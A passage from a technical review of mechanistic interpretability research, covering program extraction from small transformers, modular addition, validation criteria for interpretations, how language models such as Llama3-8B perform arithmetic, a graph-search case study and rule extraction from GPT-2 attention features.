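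In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations. Most operations are therefore still learned, and the number of lines understates how much a reader has to understand. The sorting program has five lines, but the first contains a matrix with more than 22,000 entries. A reader can still summarise the matrix by saying that its largest entries are for numbers slightly above the current one, so the program tends to pick the next larger number. However, the procedure tests the matrix itself and not the reader's summary of it.

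A program counts as faithful if it meets the 90% match described earlier, which is a stricter test for some tasks than for others. In the most-frequent-letter task, only the answer counts, so a program may disagree with the network on up to one answer in ten. When the task is to copy fifty numbers, a single disagreement makes the whole input count as a mismatch. If errors were independent, a 90% match would then require about 99.8% agreement at each position.

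The 90% threshold applies after pruning, and replacing a program's learned operations with primitives can then lower its match below 90%. This replacement lowered the match of one counting program from 94% to 86%, and that of a program that solves three interleaved majority votes from 92% to 80%. For each task, Huang and colleagues also extracted a program from another network whose match stayed above 90%.

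### The most frequent letter

Both networks for this task, the one with 56 lines and the one with 16,201,616, shrink to the same three lines. In slightly simplified notation they are:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The empty brackets in line 1 mean that there is no select operation, so all positions get equal weight. Huang and colleagues illustrate the program with the string "obro", between a start marker and a separator. That makes six tokens, and at the separator the program computes these values:

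| | o | b | r | Start marker | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens (line 1) | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Logit before scaling (line 2) | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Line 2 uses each letter's share as its logit and drops the markers. The letter o has the highest logit, so line 3 gives it the highest probability. As Huang and colleagues point out, the letter with the largest value in `a1` is the majority letter, so the program needs no separate step to compare counts.

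These three lines are a rule for the computation that a person can carry out on paper, and they predict the one-layer network's answer on 99% of test inputs. But if two letters are equally frequent, their logits are equal, and the lines do not determine which one the network will return.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten copies of the one-layer network from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different graphs of components, but all ten networks gave the same program. Unlike a circuit, the program does not specify which heads carry out each step, so networks that use different heads can have the same program.

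### Copying a list without repeats

In this task the network reads a list of distinct numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, and then writes it out again. The extracted program has seven lines. Leaving out special cases for the markers, they are:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
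6. logits2 = project(op=end_bias)
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Lines 1 and 2 label every position with the token before it, so the position of 6 gets the label 23. Suppose the network has just written 14 and 23, so the current token is 23. Line 3 finds the position labelled 23, line 4 fetches the token there, which is 6, and line 5 makes it the prediction. After 9, the only position with a matching label holds the separator, so no number gets a high logit, and the small bias in line 6 makes the end marker the prediction. A special case in line 3 starts the copy by matching the separator to the first number.

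This mechanism is known as an induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in larger language models in 2022. Huang and colleagues recovered it here without searching for it. The program also shows why the numbers must be distinct. In the list 14, 6, 23, 6, 9, two positions have the label 6, so line 4 would return an equal mixture of 23 and 9.

The accuracy figures for this program are hard to reconcile. With its primitives in place, the program copies correctly on 100% of inputs, after rounding, and the original network copies correctly on at least 99% in every length range. The two should therefore agree on nearly all inputs, but the reported match is 94%. A difference in how the researchers measured these figures probably explains the gap.

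### When a short program exists

Length generalisation means solving inputs longer than any seen in training. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths up to 150. They expected the networks that passed to be the ones with short programs, because Zhou and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones. The copying program shows why this is plausible. Its rule, "find the token that followed this one before", works for a list of any length, whereas a network that has learned a separate pattern for each position has none for positions it never needed in training.

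| Type of task | Best network generalised to longer inputs? | Tasks | Extraction succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, and the network has to list which symbols may come next. One of the successes is the language of correctly nested brackets up to four deep. Its program compares shares of tokens, as in the letter task, but enforcing the depth limit requires a count. The start marker occurs exactly once, so the network uses its share as the unit for counting. It allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker.

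The networks failed on three algorithmic tasks: copying strings with repeats, binary addition, and parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is even. The rule for parity is very short, but the best network reached 94% accuracy on training lengths and 63% on the longest strings, where guessing gives about 50%. One likely reason is that attention computes averages. Adding a single 1 to a long string barely changes the average but always changes the answer. A rule that is short in ordinary language can therefore be hard to express in a transformer's operations.

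Extraction can also fail on a network that is almost always accurate on the lengths it was trained on. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on training lengths but poor on longer ones, and tried to extract programs that matched them on the training lengths alone. They succeeded for three. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation with a constant reduced the match to nearly zero, so their computation was complicated even on inputs they handled well. Extraction also failed on the copying network at training step 1,400, when it was 99.9% accurate up to length 50 and 81% accurate on the longest lists, but succeeded once training had finished.

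Whether a network generalises is an imperfect guide to whether it has a short program. Five formal-language networks were perfectly accurate at every tested length but needed true layer normalisation. Among networks trained from different random starts, two that solved the interleaved majority task yielded programs but did not generalise, while three that copied lists with unique pairs of neighbours generalised but yielded no programs. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that no short program exists. Huang and colleagues attribute most failures to the networks rather than to the method. They support this by showing that most of the networks that yielded no program still needed many of their connections when pruned with layer normalisation intact.

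Each of these networks has at most four layers and learned one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a simple RASP program, because its training data vary so much, from grammar to knowledge of the world. They think a language model may contain short programs for particular algorithmic tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they have not tested this. Their method also assumes that a model represents positions as GPT-2 does, but most recent models represent them differently.

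### Modular addition and its several solutions

A short rule for a network's computation can also be one that few people would think of. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added numbers modulo 113. Their explanation fills in the Fourier method mentioned earlier. For addition modulo $p$, a number $a$ has the angle $\omega a$, with a frequency $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. The network combines the cosines and sines for $a$ and $b$ with the standard identities

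$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b,$$

and then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$. This is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ up to a multiple of $p$.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with $k=1$, each step round the circle is 72°, so 3 lies at 216° and 4 at 288°. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which puts it at 144°, or two steps. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2, the answer with the highest score.

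With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart, so at this frequency the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore adds scores from several frequencies. Answers that are close together at one frequency are further apart at another, and only the right answer gets the top score at all of them.

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that other networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure, and that small changes in the network's design can decide which one it learns. They called the method above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle and works from there. The midpoint of 216° and 288° is at 252°, and doubling that angle gives 504°, or 144° again. In an idealised version, the logits are proportional to

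$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle, and it makes the network's confidence depend on which numbers it adds. The factor is 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2, which has the same answer. An ideal Clock gives both sums a top score of 1. An evaluator with access to the logits might therefore be able to tell which method a network uses.

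Huang and colleagues found two programs in a single training run, in which a network learned to copy lists where no pair of neighbouring tokens appears more than once. At step 3,300 the network matched the current token and the previous token in separate select operations and added the scores. By the end of training it had built a variable with an entry for every possible triple of tokens and matched on that, though its accuracy was about the same. A description of a network's program can therefore become outdated without any change in its measured behaviour. A general language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else, so there is even less reason to assume that it adds in any one of these ways.

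### Checking an extracted description

Checking an extracted description means checking its intermediate steps as well as its answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions, which they call axioms. The analyst divides the network and the description into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha$ translates the network's activations into the description's terms, such as an angle or "the previous token is 23", and a function $\gamma$ translates these terms back into activations. The conditions cover two kinds of comparison, each made for single steps and for everything up to a given step:

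| | Compare the intermediate values | Put the description's value into the network and compare the final output |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps so far | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

Each comparison must hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on inputs from a stated distribution. Prefix equivalence, for instance, requires for every step $i$ that

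$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(\text{network's value after step } i) = \text{description's value after step } i\big] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

An analyst can estimate $\epsilon$ without labels by counting violations on a test set. If 1,000 random inputs produce none, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to about 0.4%. The estimate applies only to inputs like those in the test set, so a description checked on lists of fifty numbers may still fail on lists of a hundred.

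The conditions on prefixes are necessary because small errors add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the errors fall on different inputs, the whole description is wrong on half of all inputs, even though each step looks accurate on its own. Palumbo and colleagues find that the 2023 analysis of modular addition provided evidence similar to what the two conditions on single steps require, but none for the two conditions on prefixes. They ran the missing checks and report that the interpretation satisfies all four conditions.

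Another example is a network that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula joins ten clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$" and uses up to five variables. Fast algorithms for this problem exist, but the network identifies the clauses in its first layer and then tries different assignments of true and false to the variables. This works because five variables have only 32 assignments, but it would soon become impractical with more variables. Someone who assumed that the network used a fast algorithm would have described the wrong procedure.

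The match criterion of Huang and colleagues covers part of this. They put the simplified operations into the network and compare outputs, which is close to the right-hand column of the table, but they do not separately compare intermediate values at each step. The axioms let the analyst choose $\alpha$ for each interpretation, and a sufficiently complicated $\alpha$ could itself compute the angle of a sum from the two numbers, even if the network never did. Passing the check is therefore stronger evidence when $\alpha$ is simple.

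In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks follow the same procedure without having to describe that procedure. They count two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour, and check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the test cannot tell the networks apart.

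Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known solutions, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and compare it with the expected order and two that count to find duplicates. From each program they produced 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that shared a program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity distinguished procedures that accuracy could not.

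They also applied it to language models completing sentences such as "John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the score is reliable, an analyst could describe a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the same description to one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task.

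Scores from different experiments are harder to compare. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 naming parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, higher than the average among the four sorting programs. That does not establish that predicting text is closer to naming parts of speech than one way of sorting is to another. Sun and Toneva use 0.48 as a baseline for the scores of particular kinds of token. Full stops and closing brackets scored clearly above it, while articles and prepositions did not. This fits their guess that grammar alone is more useful for predicting the end of a sentence than for predicting the words in the middle.

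## Tasks with a textbook algorithm that language models do not follow

General language models can also add and subtract. Schools teach a short procedure for this, in which students line up the digits, work from right to left, and carry or borrow where necessary. Researchers who looked inside such models found several other mechanisms instead, and they disagree about how briefly these can be described.

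### Following "226 − 68 =" through Llama3-8B

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models that had no extra training in arithmetic. It describes Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, in the most detail. Llama3-8B treats every whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" has four tokens, and the model has to produce the answer, 158, in one step without writing any working.

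To find the circuit, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with activations from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =". The first MLP layer adds information about each number at that number's position. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the last position, the equals sign. One head copies the first number, one the operator and one the second number. Six of the model's 1,024 heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication takes 20. From layer 16 onwards, MLP layers at the last position raise the logit of the right answer. A simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's activations succeeded only at that position, from about layer 16 onwards.

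The circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96 over the four operations. To measure it, Nikankin and colleagues replace the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average, then divide the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token. They rescale this ratio so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. A score of 0.96 does not mean 96% accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, the ratio is 0.96, but the model answers incorrectly.

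This circuit contains every MLP layer, but patching neurons one at a time showed that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness. That makes about 3,200 neurons for each operation across the 16 later layers.

Many of these neurons follow a recognisable pattern. One in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It can do this without the exact answer, because the rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to place their difference in the range. Other neurons respond to remainders, such as results divisible by 8, or to digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Some respond when the two numbers are equal.

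No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose, as an invented example, that three neurons are active for "226 − 68 =" and each adds one point to the numbers that fit its pattern:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

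Only 158 gets all three points. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. It consists of many narrow patterns in no fixed order, each of which makes certain answers slightly more likely. It has no borrowing step and does not work through the digits in turn.

### Do the labels describe what the neurons do?

The researchers inspected activation patterns by eye, listed the types of heuristic they found, and wrote a program to match neurons to them. If a heuristic such as "the result is between 150 and 180" applies to, say, 5,000 prompts, the program takes the 5,000 prompts on which a neuron contributes most and counts how many of them the heuristic applies to. The neuron matches the heuristic if it applies to at least 60% of them. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons match at least one heuristic.

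The 0.6 threshold is much stricter for some heuristics than for others. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that heuristic by about 0.5. An overlap of 0.6 is very unlikely to occur by chance when the heuristic is a narrow range or a remainder after division by 15. Even when a neuron matches a heuristic, up to 40% of its strongest prompts may not fit the label.

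Switching neurons off is a better test of the labels. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts to which the heuristic applied fell from 95% to about 66% on average, and it fell less on other prompts. The labels therefore partly predict where accuracy will fall most, but the model still answered most of the affected prompts correctly. The researchers say this is because some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their label, and because other heuristics still favour the right answer.

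In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove for each prompt, drawing on all the heuristics that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with labels that did not apply. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-6.9B, whose developers have published copies saved during training. The same neurons gradually took on their final roles, and at every stage they examined, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So a better procedure does not seem to have replaced the heuristics later in training.

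### Why thousands of small rules do not make a short one

Each labelled neuron has a rule of the kind "if the result is between 150 and 180, favour the numbers in that range". To predict the model's answer, however, someone also needs to know how strongly each neuron responds and how much it favours each number. Leaving out some smaller effects, the late neurons' contribution to the logit of an answer $r$ on a prompt $x$ is

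$$\sum_{n=1}^{3200} h_n(x)\, w_n(r),$$

where $h_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n(r)$ is how much the neuron raises the logit of $r$ per unit of activation. The verbal rules keep only a rough version of this sum. They replace $h_n(x)$ with yes or no, and $w_n(r)$ with a list of favoured numbers.

The list of rules leaves out how strongly each rule pushes towards an answer, and the model's mistakes suggest that this strength matters. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more neurons had labels that applied to the wrong ones, although the researchers had suspected that too few heuristics applied to them. The total push towards the right answer was a little weaker on average for the prompts the model got wrong. A reader who had only the list of rules and counted how many favoured each answer could not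 have told which prompts the model would get wrong.

Even without strengths, the list for subtraction has 3,200 entries. The other operations need their own lists, because the important neurons for any two operations overlap by only 54% on average (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). A rule-based description of this model would need thousands of lines, although the rule for the correct answer is a single word, "subtract". Such a description would fail Fujisawa and Kanai's white-box criterion, because nobody could carry it out by hand in practice.

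A shorter description might still exist. Nikankin and colleagues caution that they defined the heuristic types from patterns that people can recognise, and that the model may use other abstractions. They could not clearly identify the patterns of the 9% of neurons that matched none of these types. If many neurons were parts of one larger pattern that nobody had looked for, the same procedure would still classify them as separate heuristics.

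Their circuits also come only from prompts that a model answers correctly. For Llama3-8B, that excludes 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications. But GPT-J, an open model from 2021, answered only 23% of the additions correctly, so a description based on those prompts leaves out the other 77%, which a rule for its outputs would also have to cover.

### Rotation, and the two pathways for 36 + 59

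One candidate for a larger pattern is rotation, the method that small networks use for modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size together with its position on four circles:

$$\text{vector for } a \approx C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big],$$

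where $C$ is a matrix of fitted numbers. They call this shape a helix, because a point that moves round a circle while its size grows at a steady rate traces out a spiral.

To add 36 and 59 this way, the model adds angles. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same as 180° after a full turn, the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. As in modular addition, a circle with a long period does not separate neighbouring numbers well, so the circle of period 100 gives only an approximate answer. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit.

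Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's vector with the helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own vector for the right number, so the helix recovers most of the effect with nine quantities per number. They also found that, in later layers, attention heads move the helices of both numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

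This account lacks its central step, because the researchers could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, as in modular addition. The helix of the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and the researchers say that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses together. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix reproduced the model's behaviour less well than a generic compression of the same size, which suggests that number vectors have further structure.

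In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which trace the features that influenced one output. For addition, they found two parallel pathways, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway gives a value near 92 and the second gives a last digit of 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

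These accounts mostly describe the same kind of computation at different levels. A neuron that responds at one angle of the period-10 circle is active whenever the sum ends in a certain digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern heuristic. A neuron that responds to the circle of period 2 or 5 would look like a remainder heuristic, and one that responds to size would look like a range heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons in GPT-J rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble a division of labour between a large circle and a small one, but this doesn't show that Claude uses circles.

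Researchers still disagree about whether the many neurons carry out one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no robust algorithm, and regard periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts the heuristic accounts with the more structured ones and says that a unified understanding "remains open".

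The neuron-level results in GPT-J are a reason for caution about the rotation account. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of important neurons with fitted sums of cosines, which preserved about 75% of the performance. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each of the 4,587 neurons they used, or about 124,000 in total. "The model adds angles" is a short and informative summary, but the version they tested on the neurons is far too long to work through by hand and still doesn't reproduce the full performance.

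### The same sum in another format, or in longer numbers

If a neuron's rule is part of how the model does arithmetic, it should hold when someone writes the same calculation differently. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They presented each calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. Accuracy varied considerably with the format. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of 2,520 multiplications in symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

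A core of neurons nevertheless mattered in all three formats, and removing it damaged performance far more than removing equally many random neurons. But only 31% of these shared neurons in Llama-3-8B belonged to exactly the same heuristic families in every format, with 54% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. Most neurons stayed in some of the same families, and the average overlap between two formats was 0.75. Still, someone who worked out a neuron's rule from sums written in symbols would often have to revise it for word problems.

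Naganna and colleagues also tested problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that both formats use the same neurons to produce the output. These neurons are in the later layers, where the model assembles the answer, so their activations from a successful run may already contain the right answer. The original fault could therefore be anywhere earlier in the network.

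When the numbers are longer, the model has to write the answer in several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for models that split numbers into single digits. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the sum one digit at a time from the left. The school method starts from the right, so each carry is known before the next column is added. Qwen3-4B writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to estimate the carry before it has written any of the digits to the right.

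Wen and colleagues propose that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity. For a given column, add up the digits in each column to its right, divide by 10 for the nearest column, by 100 for the next, and so on:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ is the sum two columns to the right, and the true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so $\Phi$ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6, and the full sum is 651.

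In this account, the model has only a noisy estimate of $\Phi$. An error of 0.05 makes no difference when $\Phi$ is 1.51, but when $\Phi$ is 0.98 it can push the estimate past 1, so the model writes a digit that is one too high. Mistakes should therefore cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues report that they do. This account is a more useful rule for the outputs than the list of heuristics because it is short and also predicts which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

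Wen and colleagues leave much of the computation unexplained because they mainly examined the last layer, where the model has nearly finished choosing the digit. They assume that the model usually adds the digits of the current column correctly. They do not establish how the earlier layers compute the column sum or the estimate of $\Phi$, and a bag of heuristics could produce both.

| Study | Models and years of release | Task | Proposed description |
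|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), Llama3-8B and 70B (2024) | Four operations on numbers up to 300 | Thousands of small heuristics |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), Llama3.1-8B (2024) | Adding numbers up to 99 | Rotation on several circles |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | Adding two-digit numbers | Parallel pathways for size and last digit |
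| Naganna and colleagues | Llama 3 and 3.2, 1B to 8B (2024) | Four operations in three formats | Shared heuristic neurons |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (2025) | Adding three ten-digit numbers | A noisy continuous carry |

Even the studies from 2026 use small models from 2024 and 2025. The leading models of 2026 may calculate differently. They can also write out intermediate steps or run a program, and when they do, the mechanisms found in the small models would explain only part of how they reach an answer.

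### Looking for a search algorithm in Llama 3.1

Finding a route through a graph, a set of points with connections between them, also has textbook algorithms. Breadth-first search visits every point one step from the start, then every point two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying the next. A case study in the position paper by Eberle and colleagues compares both algorithms with the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and 70B.

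The graph represents a hotel with seven locations. The lobby connects to rooms O and G, O connects to W and Q, and G connects to V and M. The prompt describes these connections and asks whether someone can get from the lobby to a certain room, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. A breadth-first search could visit the locations in the order lobby, O, G, W, Q, V, M, and a depth-first search could visit them in the order lobby, O, W, Q, G, V, M.

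To extract a sequence of steps from the model, the researchers assumed that each layer corresponds to one step of the search. In each layer, they found the two rooms with the most similar vectors and treated that pair as the connection the model was following. They then compared the sequence with every order in which each algorithm could explore the graph. Steps counted as matching if they came in the right order, even with other layers in between. The proportion of matching steps averaged 0.18 for breadth-first search and 0.24 for depth-first search. If these are proportions of the graph's six connections, the model matched only one or two. The 70B model gave similar results.

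Eberle and colleagues' own data cast doubt on the assumption that each layer carries out a separate step. If it did, the relations among the room vectors should change noticeably from one layer to the next. But the similarity between neighbouring layers stayed above 0.95 from layer 4 to layer 32 of the smaller model, and the researchers saw no clear steps.

The low scores count against a search that takes one step per layer and is visible in these similarities, but a transformer could search in some other way and still get them. A single search step may well take several layers, since the extracted copying program needed two attention operations to look up one item. A layer also processes all positions at once, so it can follow several connections in parallel. And the pair with the most similar vectors may not be the one the model is using.

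The model could also use a third, short procedure and work backwards from W. It would look up which room leads to W and find O, then look up which room leads to O and find the lobby. Two lookups are enough for any of the four end rooms, without exploring the rest of the graph.

The four prompts that the researchers list ask about rooms W, Q, V and M, and the right answer is "Yes" each time. A model could answer all four correctly by checking that the room's name occurs in the description, or by always saying "Yes", so a poor match with search algorithms is hardly surprising.

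The attention patterns are some evidence that the model does use the connections. The last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, and to rooms on the wrong path in only three. Attention to the goal peaked around layers 13 and 14. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the model gradually directs its attention towards the correct path instead of searching exhaustively. However, attention weights alone do not show what caused the answer, and all of this evidence comes from one small tree.

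A more informative experiment would describe some rooms with no path from the lobby, so that the model has to use the connections to answer correctly. The experimenter could then vary the number of steps to the goal and patch the activations for one connection at a time. If the model follows a path, replacing "O connects to W" should change its answer about W but not its answer about V.

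## Rules fitted to ordinary text: how many are needed and what they miss

Researchers can look inside a model for the textbook procedures for arithmetic and route finding, but predicting ordinary text has no such procedure, so they have to fit rules to what the model does. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from the weights of GPT-2 small to predict when a feature becomes active. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) builds rules from counts of token sequences in the training data to predict a model's next token.

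### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Each autoencoder has 2,048 features, and the rules describe when one of these output features is active. Their conditions refer to input features, which describe the text as it enters the head and come from an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features. In the first layer, a person can read most input features as single tokens.

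A skip-gram rule has the form "if A occurs earlier and the current token is B, the feature is active". For example, one first-layer feature follows the rule "If ... then", so it is active at "then" in "If that's his attitude, then", regardless of the words in between.

An absence rule specifies something that keeps a feature inactive. For example, another first-layer feature responds to the end of web addresses, where "com" comes after "://", but its activation drops if the text contains "twitter". The word can have this effect even from an earlier sentence, so the rule excludes more than Twitter's own addresses.

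A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. For example, one first-layer feature tends to activate more strongly when "games" appears several times in the text. Friedman and colleagues give only a few examples of counting rules and do not estimate how common they are.

A label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly would probably reflect the "If ... then" rule, but it could easily miss the exception for "twitter", which appears only in texts where the feature stays inactive.

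### Getting the rules from the weights

Friedman and colleagues calculate two scores, one for the information that an attention head brings in and one for the weight it puts on each earlier position. If $u$ is the direction of the output feature and $d_k$ is the direction of input feature $k$, the scores are

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} u, \qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_k,$$

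where $W_V$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices of learned numbers. The value score measures how much feature $k$ raises the output feature when the head brings it in. The attention score measures how strongly a position with feature $q$ attends to an earlier position with feature $k$. When both are positive, they give the skip-gram rule "$k$ ... $q$". For "If ... then", the value score is 0.139 and the attention score is 0.132.

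The scores for the web address feature explain its exception:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is close to zero, so the word lowers the activation mainly by drawing attention away from "://". In an invented example, every input feature has an activation of 10 and the head attends only to these two tokens. The model multiplies each attention score by both activations, which gives 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter". After the softmax, "://" gets only 14% of the attention, and the total signal to the output feature is 91% lower than without "twitter".

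The same weighted average also produces counting rules. If the first token of a text gets four times as much weight as one occurrence of "games", then $n$ occurrences together get $n/(n+4)$ of the weight, which is 20% for one occurrence and 50% for four. The extracted program for nested brackets used its start marker in a similar way.

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues reduce these to 10,000 candidates by taking the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features with the highest attention scores. The simpler way they rank the candidates is by multiplying the two scores. Alternatively, they attach a multiplier of 1 to each pair's attention score and calculate, on a small set of texts, how much the output feature would change if the multiplier changed slightly.

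The shortlist can miss some rules because it is based on the assumption that the same input feature both attracts attention and raises the output feature. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective, where the attention depends on that token's position and the value depends on its meaning.

### How many rules a feature needs

A list of rules predicts that a feature is active wherever at least one rule matches. Recall is the share of the feature's active positions that the rules match, and precision is the share of matched positions where the feature is active. Adding a rule can never lower recall, but it may add false positives. The ranking based on sample texts reached higher recall with fewer rules than the ranking by scores, though with lower precision.

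Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules per feature describe a majority of the features well. If every output feature in GPT-2 small's attention heads needed that many, the total would be nearly 30 million rules. This estimate is rough, because some features are rarely active and others need fewer rules, and it leaves out the MLP layers.

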